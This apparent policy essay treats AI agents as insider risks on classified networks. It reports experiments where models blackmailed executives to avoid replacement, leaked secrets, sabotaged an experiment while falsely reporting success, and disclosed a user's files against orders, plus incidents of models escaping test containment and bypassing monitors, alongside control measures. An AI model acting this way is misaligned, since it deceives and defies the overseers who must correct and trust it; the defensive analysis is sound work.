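In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard meant to help engineers build systems that meet the top security level. They argue that AI data centers need their own security standards, which engineers can update and which slow research no more than necessary. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, which implies that the industry has not reached it.

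Size is one of the few natural defenses that model weights have. If an agency capped transfers out of its model servers at 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a one-terabyte model, which is long enough for someone to notice. The add-ons that keep compartments separate are too small to have this defense. An add-on 1/128 the size of the model would be about 8 gigabytes, which takes under two hours to copy at the same speed and fits on a memory card. The thief would need to steal only the add-on if the base model is open-weight, since anyone can get that legally. An agency should therefore guard each add-on as carefully as the documents used to train it, and encrypt it with a key that no single administrator holds.

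RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level framework to the know-how behind AI systems and lists 44 ways to steal it. Some of this know-how can leak without anyone taking a file, through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A classified model's answers can leak the same way, so protecting the weights does not reduce the need to limit who may question the model.

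### Agents that leaked documents in experiments

In June 2025, researchers from Anthropic and several academic groups tested for agentic misalignment, their term for AI agents acting against the organization they work for. They put 16 models from different developers in fictional companies, gave each model a goal and access to company email, and let it send messages without approval.

The scenario closest to a classified network involved a military contractor that held sensitive blueprints. The model had a goal, such as serving American interests, and could send the company's secrets to a competitor that seemed to share that goal. According to VentureBeat, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's new direction conflicted with their goal. The Decoder reported that this happened even without a threat to replace the model. DeepSeek-R1's written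 reasoning cited a "higher national security imperative", a justification similar to those human leakers have given.

A second scenario tested blackmail. The model read emails saying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced one model's rate from 96% to 37%. When the models faced no threat and no conflict of goals, they behaved harmlessly with one exception, according to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

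The researchers also raise the main objection to their study, that skilled people had to work hard to produce this behavior. The prompts told the models that the decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds, which closed off the harmless options. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's analysis, adds that a model may be playing the "rogue AI" of science fiction, and that putting the affair in the emails encouraged the model to use it. The researchers said they had seen nothing like this in real use. According to Fortune (2025), they also said models would normally refuse harmful requests.

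The objection is a good reason not to read 96% as a forecast, but a weaker reason for an intelligence agency to relax. First, two elements of the scenario are ordinary in that setting. Serving American interests is the natural goal for a Pentagon agent, and in the spring of 2026 an agent with access to the department's email could have read that officials were about to replace its model. Second, an adversary can deliberately supply the other elements. Intelligence services have long recruited people by pretending to represent a cause those people believe in, and a planted document could deceive an AI agent in a similar way.

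The artificial setting may even have lowered the rates, making models look safer than they are. Claude blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested.

### Training the behavior away

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it seems to have behaved like the AIs in stories from its training data. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An agency that gives a commercial model a new name and personality should therefore repeat the safety tests with those in place.

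Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have not blackmailed anyone in these tests.

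An AI agent's perfect score on a misconduct test can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much. An agency choosing an AI agent should write its own test scenarios and keep them secret from the developer.

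Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models. In one invented scenario, managers at an AI company had overruled their AI agent's objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5, one of the 12, classify what happened. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Runs with secret interference | Runs with open but unauthorized interference |
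|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

In one of Gemini's cases of secret interference, the agent made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when its manager asked direct questions. Gemini also suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, so it may have been reacting to the artificial setting. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, and they warn against using the results to rank models. With only 20 runs, a model that never interfered secretly could still do so up to about 16% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

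In another case, closer to a leak, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder when it found evidence that he was cheating investors. In one run it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. On a classified network this would be an unauthorized disclosure, even though many people would admire an employee who did it. An agent that is right about the fraud could still expose an informant. Cleared employees who discover wrongdoing can take it to an inspector general, and agencies should give agents a similar channel that stays inside the network. Lynch and colleagues also describe agents that coached people to disclose confidential information, which checks on the agent's own outgoing messages would not stop.

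### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI models with loosened safety limits escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026) reported that the White House was following the case. According to Financial Express' *Insider risks*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and more than a thousand agents took part.

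Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had reached the internet during tests and interacted with outside systems. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that two of the affected organizations had not noticed.

OpenAI then began publishing reports of other misconduct by its models. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes six cases from September, in which models covered up mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. OpenAI also said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it did not consider these actions breaches.

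Mother Jones cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors and guardrails, behavior the companies make possible for internal safety testing. Most of the test results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. The risk is hard to judge without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Ten thousand incidents would be an alarming rate over a million tasks, but over ten billion tasks the rate would be one in a million.

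None of the published incidents appears to have involved a classified network. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an agency might have to classify the report of one. In October a White House task force on AI told companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. If an incident involved an agent on a Top Secret network, disclosure would have to be limited to cleared investigators, congressional committees and, in unclassified terms, the developer.

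### Which insider measures work on agents

Agencies already have a set of measures against disloyal or careless staff. The table shows how well each one transfers.

| Measure | Use against a human insider | Use against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives staff only the access their work requires | Works well, since software can change the access for every task |
| Two-person approval | Makes a leaker find an accomplice | Works if the second approver is a person or a different model |
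| Activity logs | Show investigators who did what | Work well if the agent cannot edit them |
| Withdrawal of access | Shuts out a suspect | Works fast, but has to cover every copy |
| Background check | Looks for debts, lies and foreign ties | Testing can replace part of it |
| Punishment | Deters leakers | Does not work, and threats may backfire |

Least privilege, giving each user only the access a task requires, suits agents better than people. A technician keeps the same account for years, but software can issue an agent a credential that covers one folder and expires in an hour. An agent that can open only ten reports can leak no more than those ten, whatever its motives. Microsoft recommends least privilege for both agents and employees, and says designers should expect attackers to get into the system.

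Having a second person approve every action becomes a burden when an agent works quickly. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing one day's actions takes 33 hours. Agencies should reserve human approval for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a file to a new recipient or deleting records. A second model can check the rest, but it has to be a different model. Two independent reviewers that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1%, while two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%.

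Logs of an agent's actions can be more complete than any record of a person's, because everything the agent does passes through software, but they also get long. Hugging Face's team used AI to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka reports that commercial models had refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team used an open-weight Chinese model. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from looser limits, but an agency should still test which of its models will analyze an attack before one happens.

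Staff can revoke an agent's credentials within seconds. But unlike a person, an agent may be running as hundreds of copies, which all share whatever fault made one of them misbehave. If one copy leaks classified information, security staff should suspend every agent that uses the same model and instructions for similar work until they know the cause. They also need a way to keep essential work going during the suspension, either by hand or with another model.

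Background checks are the pre-access measure that transfers least well to AI agents. An investigator predicts a person's conduct from decades of their life, whereas a model may be a few months old and its successor may behave differently. Testers can put a model through the same temptation 1,000 times, which is impossible with a human applicant, but models often recognize tests. Background checks are not reliable for people either. Investigators found some negative information about Teixeira, but he still got his clearance, and nobody passed the information to his unit.

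Punishment does not deter AI agents. The FBI's director called Teixeira's 15-year sentence "a stark warning" to others with access, but an agent has no career or freedom to lose. The nearest equivalent is to threaten it with replacement, and in the 2025 experiments that threat was one of the triggers of the misconduct. An agency should therefore withdraw an agent's access without announcing it in files the agent can read. Punishment still matters for the people who work with the agent, including an official who gives it too much access and a supervisor who ignores an alert.

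### Treating every model as a possible insider

On October 10, 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He argued that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code but cannot trace a model's behavior to particular weights or training data. Organizations nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them act. He wrote that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", but he did not claim that models are malicious.

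Satya Nadella's remedy is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that can recommend a payment but cannot make it. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists his seven principles, which include using several models, keeping evidence that nobody can alter, setting permissions outside the model, and letting an authorized person stop a model mid-task.

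This argument is strong because it does not depend on what goes on inside a model. DLA Piper regards language models as statistical tools with no intentions, while others worry that they pursue their own goals, but both views support narrow access and human approval. The approach also suits classified work, where officials already design systems on the assumption that some cleared people will betray them. An agency that followed it would have had less to fear from Anthropic or any other developer, because a sabotaged model could reach only what the agency allowed.

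Microsoft sells the kind of infrastructure that such controls need, so Nadella's proposal suits his business. That does not make it wrong, but buyers should ask whether the company that sells them a model should also sell them the system that monitors it. Nadella's principle of independent auditing suggests that it should not.

Controls outside the model also miss misconduct that stays within its permissions. An analyst's agent may lawfully read 40 reports and write a summary, and no permission check will detect that it left out the most important one. Gemini's false report of success was a failure like this. Agencies can catch some of these cases by giving the same task to a different model or having a person redo a random sample. If an agent distorts 1 summary in 200 and staff redo 5% of all summaries, they would catch the first distorted one after about 4,000 summaries on average.

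Classification makes it harder to check an AI agent independently. If an agent works across five compartments, its log carries all five labels, so the agency has to give one more person access to all five to review it, and that person becomes an insider risk too. If each compartment had its own agent, people who already have access to that compartment could read the agent's log.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should hold the emergency brake. On a classified network, the person authorized to use it should work for the agency and not be the commander who depends on the agent's results. Staff should also practice stopping the agent, because halting it partway through a task may leave files half changed or orders sent to some units and not others.
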